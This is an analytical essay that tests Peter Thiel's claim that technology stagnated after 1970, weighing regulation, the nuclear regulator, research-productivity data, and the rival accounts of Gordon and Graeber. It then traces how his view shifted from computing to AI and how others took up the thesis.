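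If Thiel is right that the slowdown is over-determined, that is awkward for him, because removing one of several sufficient causes, such as regulation, would not end it.

Thiel considers two explanations, which he calls nature and nurture. The first is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. The second, which he favours, is that people became averse to risk and science became "feminized, bureaucratic, and regulated". He offers no evidence that science was feminized, and women earned fewer than one in ten American science and engineering doctorates in 1970. He prefers the nurture explanation partly because it is more optimistic and partly because he finds the alternative self-serving, since scientists who failed would rather blame the subject than themselves, but neither is a reason to think it true.

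Thiel's experience as an investor is better evidence. He has invested in nuclear and biotechnology companies, and he says there are a decent number of good ideas but that getting them past regulators is "wickedly tricky". He argues that the universities can't be the whole problem if a reactor takes fifteen years to build instead of two. He told Cowen in 2015 that a software company might cost $100,000 to start, while taking a drug through the FDA might cost a billion. But much of that billion pays for trials of drugs that turn out not to work, which is due to the difficulty of biology as much as to the FDA.

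Thiel also blames the way governments fund science. He thinks Los Alamos, where physicists built the atomic bomb, succeeded because the army put a lot of money into what had been a free market of scientists. But he thinks the bureaucracy it left behind did harm for decades. He says that in the 1950s and 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was run by one person who knew twenty great people and gave them money. In his account, formal applications and peer review replaced this in the 1970s, and eccentric scientists lost out.

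Thiel has a point about the Pentagon, which Congress barred in 1969 from funding research without a direct military purpose. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic medical research, has used panels of outside scientists to judge applications since the 1940s, so peer review was already established there during the decades he admires. He also complains that only about 2 per cent of NIH grants go to scientists under 40. Bureaucracy could explain that, but scientists may also have more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones argued this about inventors in 2009, after finding that they were getting older before their first patent and working in larger teams.

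### Fear after Los Alamos

The explanation Thiel finds most convincing is that people came to see science as a trap. He thinks the atomic bomb started this change, but because progress continued after 1945, he has to assume the effect took about 25 years. He told the Hoover Institution that people "woke up one day" around 1970, realised they could blow up the world twenty times over, and wondered what the point was. In The Harvard Salient, he added that the baby boomers had read Dr. Seuss as children instead of Tintin and the Hardy Boys, which he thought left them more interested in going to Woodstock than to the moon.

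The childhood theory doesn't fit the dates. The oldest boomers were about eleven when *The Cat in the Hat* came out in 1957 and twenty-four in 1970, too young to be running laboratories, airlines or government agencies. If their reading had slowed technology, the effect should have appeared in the 1980s or 1990s, but American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s.

If fear of weapons slowed other technologies, it should have slowed computing too. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, and its first major job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. In the early 1960s, the Minuteman missile and Apollo programmes bought most of the integrated circuits that American firms made. Computers had both civilian and military uses from the start. Thiel could reply that the public never thought of them as weapons.

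But the public did find computers frightening. In *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future*, the columnist Virginia Postrel (2014) recalls that *Time* warned in 1961 that automation was wiping out jobs, and that at least nine episodes of the original *Star Trek* were about threatening or out-of-control computers. The only time a majority of Americans thought Apollo was worth its cost was July 1969, the month of the landing. If people worried this much while technology was advancing quickly, worry alone can't have stopped it.

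Postrel thinks mid-century Americans were hopeful because they remembered epidemics, crowded walk-ups and ironing in summer, and could see that life had improved. Then freeways destroyed neighbourhoods, insecticides harmed eagles' eggs, and many people stopped seeing such changes as progress. She agrees with Thiel that politics has made it harder "to innovate with atoms than with bits".

Her account suggests a better version of his. Perhaps fear was nothing new in 1970, but frightened people had gained the legal power to stop things. From that year, federal agencies had to study the environmental effects of major projects, and opponents could challenge those studies in court. In 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flight over land. Both dates fit the timing of the slowdown.

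### The bomb and the nuclear regulator

Thiel's main example is nuclear power. He says the official explanation for its slowdown is the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. In his alternative explanation, India exploded a bomb in 1974 after Canada and the United States gave it reactor technology, and the US government then set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the late 1970s. He says the NRC's official task was safety, but its "real mandate" was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

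Parts of this are right. India's test in May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. Thiel is also right to doubt that accidents explain the decline. American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and none after 1978, so orders had stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

His account of the regulator is much weaker, because the plan to create it was older than the Indian test, even though the NRC itself came sooner after the test than he says. President Nixon proposed splitting up the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1973, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to do so that December. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974) reported on its own version in June 1974 and called the new regulator a "Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission". *Atomic Fission* (Wellock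 and Boyle, 2025) records that President Ford signed the law creating the NRC on 11 October 1974 and that the commission opened on 19 January 1975.

According to the NRC's *Our History*, Congress acted because the old commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics had been calling its safety rules too weak since the 1960s. The agency's own account can't rule out a hidden motive, but the 1973 bill is evidence that doesn't depend on what anyone says about motives.

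Nuclear weapons were a real but secondary concern. The same history describes substantial work on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists and would-be nuclear states. The United States responded to India's nuclear test mainly with export controls and President Carter's 1977 decision to stop supporting commercial reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. New power stations in the United States would not have given another country a bomb. Japan, West Germany and South Korea were more obvious risks because they had no nuclear weapons, yet all three kept completing reactors in the 1980s.

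Thiel also treats the shortage of approved reactor designs as a sign of the hidden mandate. But the NRC certified a South Korean company's design, which it would be unlikely to do if it were secretly trying to keep reactor technology from spreading.

(He credits the promise of power "too cheap to meter" to Eisenhower, but it came from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.)

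The collapse in orders has more ordinary causes. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, interest rates rose, and construction costs soared. Regulators contributed by changing safety requirements while plants were under construction. Thiel could therefore drop the story about India and still argue that regulation did serious damage.

### A hundred times as many PhDs

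Thiel's claim that the average scientist is 99 per cent less productive than one in the 1920s appears to support his case against universities. He gets the figure by dividing the same amount of progress among 100 times as many PhDs.

The starting year affects the result somewhat but hardly changes the conclusion. American universities awarded about 600 doctorates in 1920, 2,300 in 1930 and nearly 58,000 in 2023. The increase is about 94-fold from 1920 but only 25-fold from 1930, so starting in 1930 would make the fall 96 per cent.

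A more doubtful assumption is that the number of PhDs measures research effort. Many important inventors of the 1920s had no doctorate, and many people who earn one today don't go into research. The calculation also assumes equal progress, although there is no common unit for measuring advances as different as penicillin and quantum mechanics.

A lower average also doesn't mean that any particular scientist has become less productive. If there was one brilliant physicist in 1925, and there are a hundred physicists today, of whom one is just as productive and the others discover nothing, average productivity has fallen by 99 per cent. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that a milder version of this happened as research expanded and drew in people with less aptitude for it. They estimate that the average ability of researchers fell substantially.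 On this view, part of the decline in average productivity is a temporary effect of expansion, which should fade once research stops taking a growing share of workers.

Harder problems and worse institutions would both lower the average, so even a true fall of 99 per cent wouldn't be enough to identify the cause.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The main rival to Thiel's explanation starts from much the same arithmetic, with better data. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use this equation:

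*growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers*

They measure the growth rate directly, for example from crop yields. To get the effective number of researchers, they usually divide research spending by the pay of highly educated workers. A company that spends $10 million when such workers earn $100,000 counts as having 100 researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a field growing at a fixed percentage for ever.

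"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a steady 35 per cent a year, in line with Moore's law. Research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity, or growth per unit of research effort, fell eighteenfold. That is a fall of 6.8 per cent a year, which halves productivity about every ten years. Other ways of counting the industry's research give a fall of between eightfold and 26-fold.

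| Field | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Average fall, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8 |
| Maize seed, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9 |
| Soybean seed, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3 |
| Wheat seed, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.1 |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 3.5 |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | 5.1 |
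| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 7.2 |
| Whole US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 5.1 |

The crop figures count only research on seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on pesticides and other crop protection, the fall in research productivity for maize shrinks to twelvefold, and productivity for cotton rises slightly, the only increase among their crop estimates.

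"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses a different method for medicine because life expectancy doesn't grow by a steady percentage. For each disease, it estimates the years of life saved by falling death rates and divides them by the number of published clinical trials. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. This is the paper's weakest evidence. Research productivity falls only 1.2-fold when all cancer publications are counted instead of just trials. Counting papers as research effort also makes ideas seem to be getting harder to find if scientists publish more trivial papers to win promotion.

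Regulation could distort measured research productivity in the same way. If the FDA demands larger trials, companies spend more on each new drug and measured productivity falls, even if the biology is no harder than before. Much of the table is therefore compatible with Thiel's explanation. Chips are the important case because companies don't need a regulator's permission to sell a faster processor. If regulation were the main reason for falling research productivity, productivity should have held up in chips, but it fell faster there than in the economy as a whole.

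#### What this does to the computing exception

Computing kept advancing quickly even though its research productivity was also falling, because chip makers spent more and more on research. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level while productivity fell just as far, chip density would have been growing by about 2 per cent a year by 2014, doubling every 36 years instead of every two. This calculation overstates the slowdown somewhat if, as Bloom and colleagues suspect, the rush of researchers helped to use up easier ideas that would otherwise have lasted longer.

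Part of the question, then, is why companies were willing to pay for eighteen times as much research. Each generation of chips opened new markets, from pocket calculators to phones, and sales in those markets paid for the next generation. A slightly faster airliner doesn't attract new customers on that scale.

#### The timing problem

Falling research productivity doesn't explain why progress slowed around 1970. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity across the whole economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s and eightfold since the 1960s, which implies a fall of about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s. That is roughly 5 per cent a year in both periods. Discovery was already getting harder throughout the decades that Thiel admires, but growing research effort offset the decline.

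Research effort may have stopped growing as quickly. American spending on research and development fell from about 2.8 per cent of GDP in 1964 to 2.1 per cent in the late 1970s, as the space race wound down. The timing fits the slowdown fairly well, though research usually takes years to affect productivity, so the cuts can hardly explain the slowdown's first years. Spending has risen a great deal over the whole period, which is why Thiel rejects this kind of explanation, but it did not do so in the years when the slowdown began.

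#### Later challenges

Some economists doubt that ideas have become harder to find. One objection, made in a short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, is that constant percentage growth may be the wrong benchmark. If progress is instead measured by the number of transistors added to each chip, a chip researcher in 2014 contributed about 165,000 times as much as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

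Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a larger objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of new ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. If plant breeders create excellent seeds but farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate. Fort and colleagues instead count patents, using census records of American firms since 1977, and find that patents per dollar of research have risen. A 10 per cent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with 2.6 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 per cent more by 2016.

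More patents could just mean more trivial patents, so researchers also look at breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. It attributes the slowdown to markets becoming worse at moving business to the best firms. Suppose two firms split a market equally, one producing 100 units an hour and the other 200, for an average of 150. Both find ideas that raise their output per hour by 10 per cent, but the better firm's share slips to 40 per cent. The average then rises only to 154, instead of the 165 it would have reached with equal shares.

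This supports Thiel's thesis if regulation is what protects the weaker firms, but neither Fort and colleagues nor Asterisk shows that it is. Their evidence also starts in 1977, after the slowdown had begun. The new ideas may also be mostly in computing. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services reached 66 per cent. That category includes software along with other industries, so patents may be flourishing in computing while new ideas in physical technologies become scarcer.

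The findings of *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing, are harder to explain that way. The paper reports that the returns to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that new knowledge also became obsolete faster as technological rivalry grew. Firms may be inventing effectively but losing much of the benefit to their competitors' next inventions.

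### Inventions that happen only once

Robert Gordon's explanation better fits the date of the slowdown. He argues that the century after 1870 was special because great inventions, including electric light, the internal combustion engine and running water, transformed daily life, and a country can make most of those changes only once. Once every house has a tap, nobody has to carry water, and a better tap saves little more work. By about 1970 Americans had made most of these changes, so growth slowed.

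In 2012, Gordon asked readers whether they would rather keep running water and indoor toilets but use only the electronics of 2002, or have every gadget invented since then but give up the plumbing. Most people choose the plumbing. This shows that plumbing matters more than a decade of gadgets, but the comparison is unfair because sanitation developed over several thousand years.

Gordon expected computing to have a smaller effect because it mainly changed communication, entertainment and information. He regards the productivity boom from 1996 to 2004 as temporary. His account fits the slowdown in life expectancy gains well. Bloom and colleagues report that American life expectancy rose by about 3.8 years a decade in the first half of the twentieth century and 1.8 years a decade after 1950. Saving infants from infection adds many years of life, but once nearly all infants survive, further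 gains have to come from helping old people live longer.

Tanner Greer puts the decisive inventions even earlier. On his blog The Scholar's Stage, he draws on the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who argues that inventors created the basis of modern life between 1867 and 1914. Smil's list includes steam turbines, electric motors, reinforced concrete and synthetic ammonia for fertiliser. Smil imagines that a great engineer from 1800 would barely understand the electricity system of 1900, while Thomas Edison would recognise nearly all the main parts of the late twentieth-century grid.

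Greer concludes that the 1950s were less an age of invention than a time when ordinary Americans got what inventors had worked out before the First World War. If the burst of invention had ended half a century before Woodstock, the hippies can't have caused the slowdown. In a 1967 passage that Postrel quotes, the management writer Peter Drucker similarly thought that, apart from plastics, the industries behind fifty years of growth had rested on technologies already well known in 1913, and that only the computer might change this.

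The weakness of Smil's test is that a technology can improve and still be recognisable. A reader of Greer's blog replied that a ten-year-old and a fifteen-year-old also have all the same parts. Smil himself ranks some later inventions, namely nuclear fission, rockets and solid-state electronics, with the great ones from before 1914. Penicillin and the jet engine also came after that date.

Greer also wonders whether universities are to blame, since he thinks the great inventions came before academic science. Smil's list fits that idea poorly, because Heinrich Hertz demonstrated electromagnetic waves and Fritz Haber synthesised ammonia when each was a professor at Karlsruhe.

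Gordon and Greer both expect progress to stay slow unless something comparable to electricity turns up. A 2011 column excerpted in HotAir's *Where are the other Steve Jobses?* was more hopeful. It suggested that researchers climb one hill, find the problem more complicated than they thought, and have to go back to fundamentals before climbing a steeper one. On this view, genetics and cancer research were in the dip between the two hills. Recent advances in gene editing fit the idea, but it gives no way to predict how long a dip will last.

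### Graeber's version from the left

The anthropologist David Graeber, who debated Thiel in 2014, agreed with him that technology had disappointed. In a 2012 essay for *The Baffler*, Graeber blamed capital and bureaucracy. He thought that from about the 1970s, governments and companies moved research away from technologies that might have transformed society and towards those that helped them control it. Companies also had less reason to build robot factories because they could move production to countries with cheap labour. Managers took over universities, he argued, and scholars spent their time writing grant applications and competing with each other instead of following odd ideas.

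The last part closely resembles Thiel's complaint about peer review, though Thiel blames government and Graeber blamed the spread of corporate management to everything. Graeber's view would also explain why computing kept advancing, since he would expect a lot of money to go into machines that help employers monitor workers, banks trade and governments watch people.

Graeber's point about cheap labour is persuasive, since a factory owner who can hire workers for a few dollars a day won't pay much for a robot. His claim about control is harder to test. Medicine ought to count against it, because governments and companies have spent enormous sums on cancer research, which doesn't help them control anyone. Graeber suggested that drugs such as Prozac and Ritalin keep people working, but one could interpret almost any drug as a means of discipline, so the claim doesn't rule out much.

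### Can computing decide between them?

Thiel's explanation, that regulation slowed other fields, and the explanation that physical limits slowed them both predict that chips would improve faster than aircraft. Computing had few rules, but it also had unusual room for physical improvement. A transistor only has to switch a current, and engineers could make it thousands of times smaller before the size of atoms became a limit. An airliner has to be large enough to carry people, and the drag on it rises sharply near the speed of sound.

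Washing machines, bicycles and hand tools have been lightly regulated, as chips have, but have changed much less since 1970, which suggests that light regulation isn't enough to produce rapid progress. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner faced no environmental lawsuits, yet it carried passengers for less than a year. But South Korea has built nuclear reactors for a fraction of what recent American ones cost, using much the same physics, so American institutions must explain a good part of the difference.

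*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, up to a 2024 law and an executive order from President Trump. These latest reforms are a rough test of whether regulation was the main obstacle. If it was, American reactors should become much cheaper and quicker to build once the new rules take hold. If they still cost several times as much as South Korea's, the trouble probably lies in construction and management, which new rules won't fix.

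## How did a hope placed in computers become a hope placed in AI?

Thiel was funding AI research six years before he wrote "The End of the Future", but for years he expected little from it in the near term. In 2014 he called machines replacing people a worry for the twenty-second century, and in 2015 he told Tyler Cowen that AI felt "slightly overhyped". He began to treat it as the main technological hope only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Even then he compared it with the internet of the late 1990s, which in his view had not ended the stagnation. AI became "the only thing we have" partly because it got much better and partly because Thiel had lost faith in some of the alternatives.

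### The early money

Thiel began funding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2005, according to a book excerpt in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had co-founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI, then decided that such a machine would be extremely dangerous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe. In 2006 Thiel, the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The second summit opened with a party for about a hundred guests at Thiel's San Francisco townhouse, where a writer for Reason first met him.

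The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Top Contributors*, a MIRI list last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000. That makes the foundation MIRI's fifth-largest donor ever, just behind Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. But the list puts the foundation under past contributors, which means it has given less than $500 in the past five years.

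The other two commitments were to organizations that build AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, got to know Thiel around the time they spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Founders Fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for at least $400 million. In December 2015 OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit and named Thiel among the donors who had together committed $1 billion. It didn't say how much each had promised, and it later reported that as a non-profit it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Thiel's 2015 pledge was a gift that earned him no shares, although *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, calls him a founding investor in OpenAI.

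All this shows that Thiel took very capable AI seriously when few other investors did. It is much weaker evidence of when he expected it, because an investment can make sense even if the investor believes the company will almost certainly fail. For example, a $1 million stake with a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth $100 million would return $5 million on average.

His gifts are even harder to interpret. Thiel told Cowen in 2015 that he wanted to fund only unpopular causes, because popular ones would find money anyway. By that rule, a donation to an AI institute mostly shows that he thought other donors were neglecting it. His foundation also funded work in other fields. Fortune reported in 2014 that the foundation's Breakout Labs programme supported only "hard tech" start-ups and turned away anything involving websites, social media or information technology.

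Thiel also disagreed with some of the people he funded. He told Cowen that Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, with its charts of accelerating progress, was "hyperoptimistic". He has since fallen out with Yudkowsky, whom he once funded, and used him as an example in a September 2025 lecture about the Antichrist.

### "The only thing left"

In July 2012 Thiel debated Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, at a *Fortune* conference in Aspen. Barnett (2012), in *Transcript*, records Thiel explaining why computing had become the exception. Thiel said the government had "outlawed everything having to do with the world of stuff", so talented people had gone into computers and finance. He compared them with the brilliant people in the Soviet Union who became chess grandmasters because the state let them do little else. He said regulators were now closing in on finance as well, so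 "the only thing left at this point will be computers".

Thiel would say nearly the same thing about AI thirteen years later, but in 2012 he meant it as a complaint. He added that Moore's law was good if you were a computer, and wondered how good it was for human beings.

Schmidt brought up AI, predicting that phones would lead to a "perfect buddy" that could answer questions, make suggestions and help with medicine. Thiel didn't pursue the subject and instead criticized Google for holding so much cash. If technology were really accelerating, he argued, a company with $30 billion or more in cash should be able to invest all of it and get its money back many times over. Since Google wasn't doing so, he concluded that it must have run out of ideas and that anyone who bought its shares was betting *against* innovation in search. Schmidt answered that companies usually run short of recruits,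 buildings and regulatory permission before they run short of cash.

In hindsight, Schmidt won this exchange. A month earlier, Google researchers had presented a neural network that learned to recognise cats from frames of online video without labelled examples. Within two years Google had bought DeepMind, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most of its rivals. But Thiel had a point about monopolies. Google had a search business to protect, and it left OpenAI to turn the transformer into a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

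Thiel stated the claim that computing is the only hope almost in full in April 2013, when he debated the investor Marc Andreessen at the Milken Institute's annual conference. In the opening statements, which Vator published, he repeated that only computing had escaped the slowdown. He said people could only "hope and pray" that the computer revolution would speed up, and that "computers alone will save us all".

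He was being sarcastic. He thought computing might be slowing down too, and pointed out that Google and Amazon, both founded in the 1990s, were worth two or three times as much as all American companies created since 2000 combined. This was a weak argument, because the younger companies had had less time to grow. Facebook, founded in 2004, and Tesla, founded in 2003, have each since been worth more than $1 trillion. He mentioned AI once, in a list of things people could be working on, along with quantum computing, space technology and cures for cancer and Alzheimer's. He called himself the optimist of the two because he believed the country could do much better than it was.

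Andreessen replied that important inventions usually look like toys at first. J.P. Morgan had refused to invest in Ford because he thought cars were playthings for the rich, and newspapers had mocked the internet in the mid-1990s. Andreessen also expected cheap communication to speed up other fields by helping inventors find each other and combine what they knew. His examples prove less than he thought, since many things that look like toys never become important. But they were a fair warning to Thiel, who underrated AI for the next few years.

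### Computers as a means

Thiel's 2014 book *Zero to One* makes clear that he did not want to rely on computers. In the excerpt that Fortune printed, he defines technology as "any new and better way of doing things" and sees no reason to limit it to computing. He separates horizontal progress, which means copying what works, such as building a hundred typewriters, from vertical progress, which means doing something new, such as turning a typewriter into a word processor. He argues that since 1971 the world has had a great deal of horizontal progress, through globalisation, but little vertical progress outside information technology.

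Thiel thinks this can't last. If China doubles its energy production with existing technology, it also doubles its air pollution. On this argument, better computers alone would never be enough, because the world was short of clean energy.

In a later chapter of the book, about AI, Thiel argues that computers and people are good at different things and so work best together. His example is PayPal, which in 2000 was losing more than $10 million a month to credit-card fraud. Software alone couldn't stop the thieves, who changed their methods within hours, so the engineers had it flag suspicious payments and left the final decision to human analysts. Thiel is dismissive of "strong AI", meaning machines that match or outdo people at everything, and compares it to a cosmic lottery ticket. It might bring utopia or ruin, but he didn't expect anyone to find out this century.

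The following year Cowen asked Thiel which breakthrough would end the stagnation, and suggested AI or biotechnology. Thiel thought AI was overhyped and biotechnology too heavily regulated. He preferred technologies on the boundary between bits and atoms, such as self-driving cars, and said the "most natural hope" was that information technology would broaden and start to affect the physical world.

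Thiel was even more sceptical when he took questions from the audience. He said he distrusted the consensus that AI was just around the corner and thought it was further off. It bothered him that everyone gave self-driving cars as their example, since that suggested there weren't many others. He guessed that such cars might replace 1 per cent of the workforce at most and raise productivity by a few per cent. If that meant 3 per cent over a decade, it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, which he reasonably called "not that transformative". He made his pledge to OpenAI that December.

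Thiel also described to Cowen how a hope held by default can reinforce itself. Success in software attracts ambitious people, who then produce more success, he said, while no "halfway sane parent" would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering. The same could now be happening with AI. If so, AI leads other fields partly because people expect it to, and that part of its lead is little evidence of how much the other fields could have achieved.

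### After ChatGPT

For the next few years Thiel talked about AI mainly as a political problem. In a 2018 debate with the investor Reid Hoffman, he said that cryptocurrency was libertarian and AI was communist, because AI helps whoever holds the most data to control everyone else. In a 2019 article for *The New York Times*, he called AI a military technology and criticised Google for opening an AI laboratory in China. He also wrote that the real power of AI lay in mundane tasks such as recognising images and analysing data, and told readers to forget the science fiction. AI with these abilities might be very important for surveillance and targeting without making anyone much richer.

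ChatGPT changed Thiel's view. He has since said that it effectively passed the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough that a judge can't tell it from a person. Computer scientists had treated passing it as the great goal of their field for some sixty years, and Thiel was struck by how little fuss people made when a machine did it.

Thiel's forecasts were still fairly cautious. In Conversations with Tyler (2024), recorded that February, he said he had heard that AI models would be able to solve every US Mathematical Olympiad problem within three to five years. He expected this to hurt people who are good at mathematics more than people who are good with words. Seventeen months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a harder competition.

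Thiel was also raising his estimate of how much the public feared AI. In an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, which *Thiel on AI and Racing with China* excerpts, he said that the "scary, dystopian AI narrative" was the more compelling one and that the people warning about AI were winning the arguments. One reader of the post concluded that Thiel was becoming more sympathetic to them but expected humanity to succeed in shutting AI down.

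### What he told Ross Douthat

Thiel gave his fullest estimate of AI's importance in June 2025, when Ross Douthat interviewed him for *The New York Times*. He said AI was "more than a nothing burger" and less than a total transformation of society. He tentatively put it on roughly the scale of the internet in the late 1990s. He thought the internet had added perhaps 1 per cent a year to economic growth for ten or fifteen years. He wasn't sure that AI would be enough to end the stagnation.

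An extra one per cent a year is large by the standards of this debate. Over ten to fifteen years it would make the economy 10 to 16 per cent bigger than it would otherwise have been. By Robert Gordon's figures, annual growth in American output per hour fell by 1.2 percentage points after 1970. If AI added a full point without longer working hours, it would close most of that gap for as long as the boost lasted. Thiel's doubt makes sense only if he expects the boost to run out. That is reasonable given his comparison, since the productivity boom of the late 1990s ended within about a decade.

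Thiel then made the remark that people quote, saying of AI, "It's the only thing we have." He immediately added that it was a little unhealthy for progress to be so unbalanced. He wanted it to be "multidimensional" and said he would like people to be going to Mars and finding cures for dementia, but he would take AI if that was all there was. Critics who present him as an AI enthusiast tend to omit these reservations, as do some of his admirers.

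Douthat asked Thiel about the theory, popular in Silicon Valley, that a superintelligent AI would soon solve the problems of the physical world as well. Thiel doubted it. He said people in the industry are fixated on intelligence, but the world already has many very clever people, and progress has stalled for other reasons. Perhaps some problems have no solution, he suggested, or society doesn't tolerate the eccentrics who would solve them. An AI that was clever in a conformist way might not help with that. He still thought people should try AI, because the alternative was "total stagnation".

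These two opinions are hard to reconcile. If regulation and conformity hold back reactors and drugs, as Thiel has argued since 2011, then removing them is an alternative to AI, and stagnation without AI would be a choice rather than a certainty. He could reply that he has asked for those changes for years and mostly not got them.

The interview also suggests that Thiel's other hopes had shrunk. He said that 2024 was the year Musk stopped believing in Mars as a political project, a place where people could escape earthly governments. In his telling, Musk boasted to Hassabis that he was making humanity an interplanetary species, and Hassabis replied that his AI would be able to follow Musk to Mars. The story is second-hand, and SpaceX still builds very large rockets. But it shows how the claim that computing is the only hope can get stronger without any change in AI, because when computers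 are the great hope "by default", each disappointment elsewhere makes them look more important.

### Has his estimate risen since?

In 2015, Thiel thought AI was overhyped and that its best-known application would add a few per cent to productivity in total. By 2025, when he spoke to Douthat, he expected AI to add several times as much.

His 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient doesn't go any further. When the interviewer asks what could undo the stagnation, he brings up an "AI revolution", but only to complain that universities contributed shockingly little to it. (He is mostly right about the past decade, in which companies built nearly all the leading systems, but the breakthrough that started the boom, a 2012 program for recognising images, came from Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto.) He goes on to say that private companies can still make progress "at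 the margins", the phrase he used with Cowen in 2015. He uses AI as an example of research done outside the universities and doesn't say that it will end the stagnation, though this was the obvious place to say so if he had come to believe it.

His investments don't settle the matter either, because an investor can believe in a technology and still think one company's shares are overpriced. Thiel's hedge fund sold its entire holding in the chipmaker Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025, which many commentators took as a sign that he thought AI was in a bubble. A few months later, Founders Fund helped lead a $30 billion investment in the AI company Anthropic.

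### Who took up the thesis

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had links to Thiel well before ChatGPT. Thiel supplied much of the $21 million for Altman's first investment fund in 2012. The next year Altman argued on his blog that democracy works badly without economic growth, because politics becomes a fight over how to divide what there is. Thiel had made nearly the same argument in his essay. As president of the start-up school Y Combinator from 2014, Altman looked for companies working on energy and biotechnology. That year's intake included Helion, which is trying to build a fusion reactor, and the nuclear company now called Oklo. In 2021 he put $375 million of his own money into Helion.

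Altman's interest in physical technology may owe as much to his own enthusiasms as to Thiel, but he was more hopeful than Thiel. He hoped that computing, which Thiel had exempted from the stagnation, could end it everywhere else. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", he imagined housing, food and clothing halving in price every two years because AI and robots would do most of the work.

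Andreessen later took up a complaint close to the one he had argued against in 2013, when he defended Twitter against unfavorable comparisons with flying cars. In his April 2020 essay "It's Time to Build", he asked where the supersonic aircraft, the high-speed trains "and yes, the flying cars" were. He blamed a lack of will rather than a lack of ideas.

The thesis has reached Washington partly through people who worked for Thiel. J.D. Vance heard him speak at Yale Law School in 2011, and wrote in a 2020 essay for the Catholic magazine *The Lamp* that the talk was the most significant moment of his time there. As Vance remembered it, Thiel connected the stagnation of technology with the way ambitious graduates compete for the same few prestigious jobs. Vance later joined one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel spent about $15 million supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

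As vice president, Vance has explained the stagnation differently from Thiel. At a conference held by Andreessen's firm in March 2025, he argued that globalisation's "hunger for cheap labor" had been bad for innovation, because a company that can hire cheaply abroad has less reason to invent better machines. Thiel mostly blames regulation and culture, so Vance's explanation is closer to David Graeber's. Vance sounded more like Thiel at an AI summit in Paris a month earlier, where he said that AI could bring a new industrial revolution on a par with the steam engine, but that overregulation could prevent it.

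Michael Kratsios, Thiel's former chief of staff and now director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, follows the 2011 essay much more closely. In a speech in Texas in April 2025, he complained that American passenger planes were slower than they used to be, that trains crawled, and that "our cars do not fly." He blamed regulations from the 1970s onward and said, "Stagnation was a choice." Thiel had said much the same to Andreessen in 2013, when he called the slowdown "a cultural decision."

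These officials share Thiel's complaint about the past but expect far more from AI than he does. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Kratsios signed in July 2025, opens by promising an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, all at once. A month earlier, Thiel told Douthat he wasn't sure AI would end the stagnation.

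## Is AI the only source of technological hope left?

AI is probably the fastest-moving major technology, but other fields are advancing too, and most of the big advances in physical technology since 2011 owed little to AI. When Thiel calls AI "the only thing we have", he could mean that AI is improving faster than anything else, that nothing else is improving much, or that nothing else would improve without AI. Each claim needs different evidence, and only the first holds up well.

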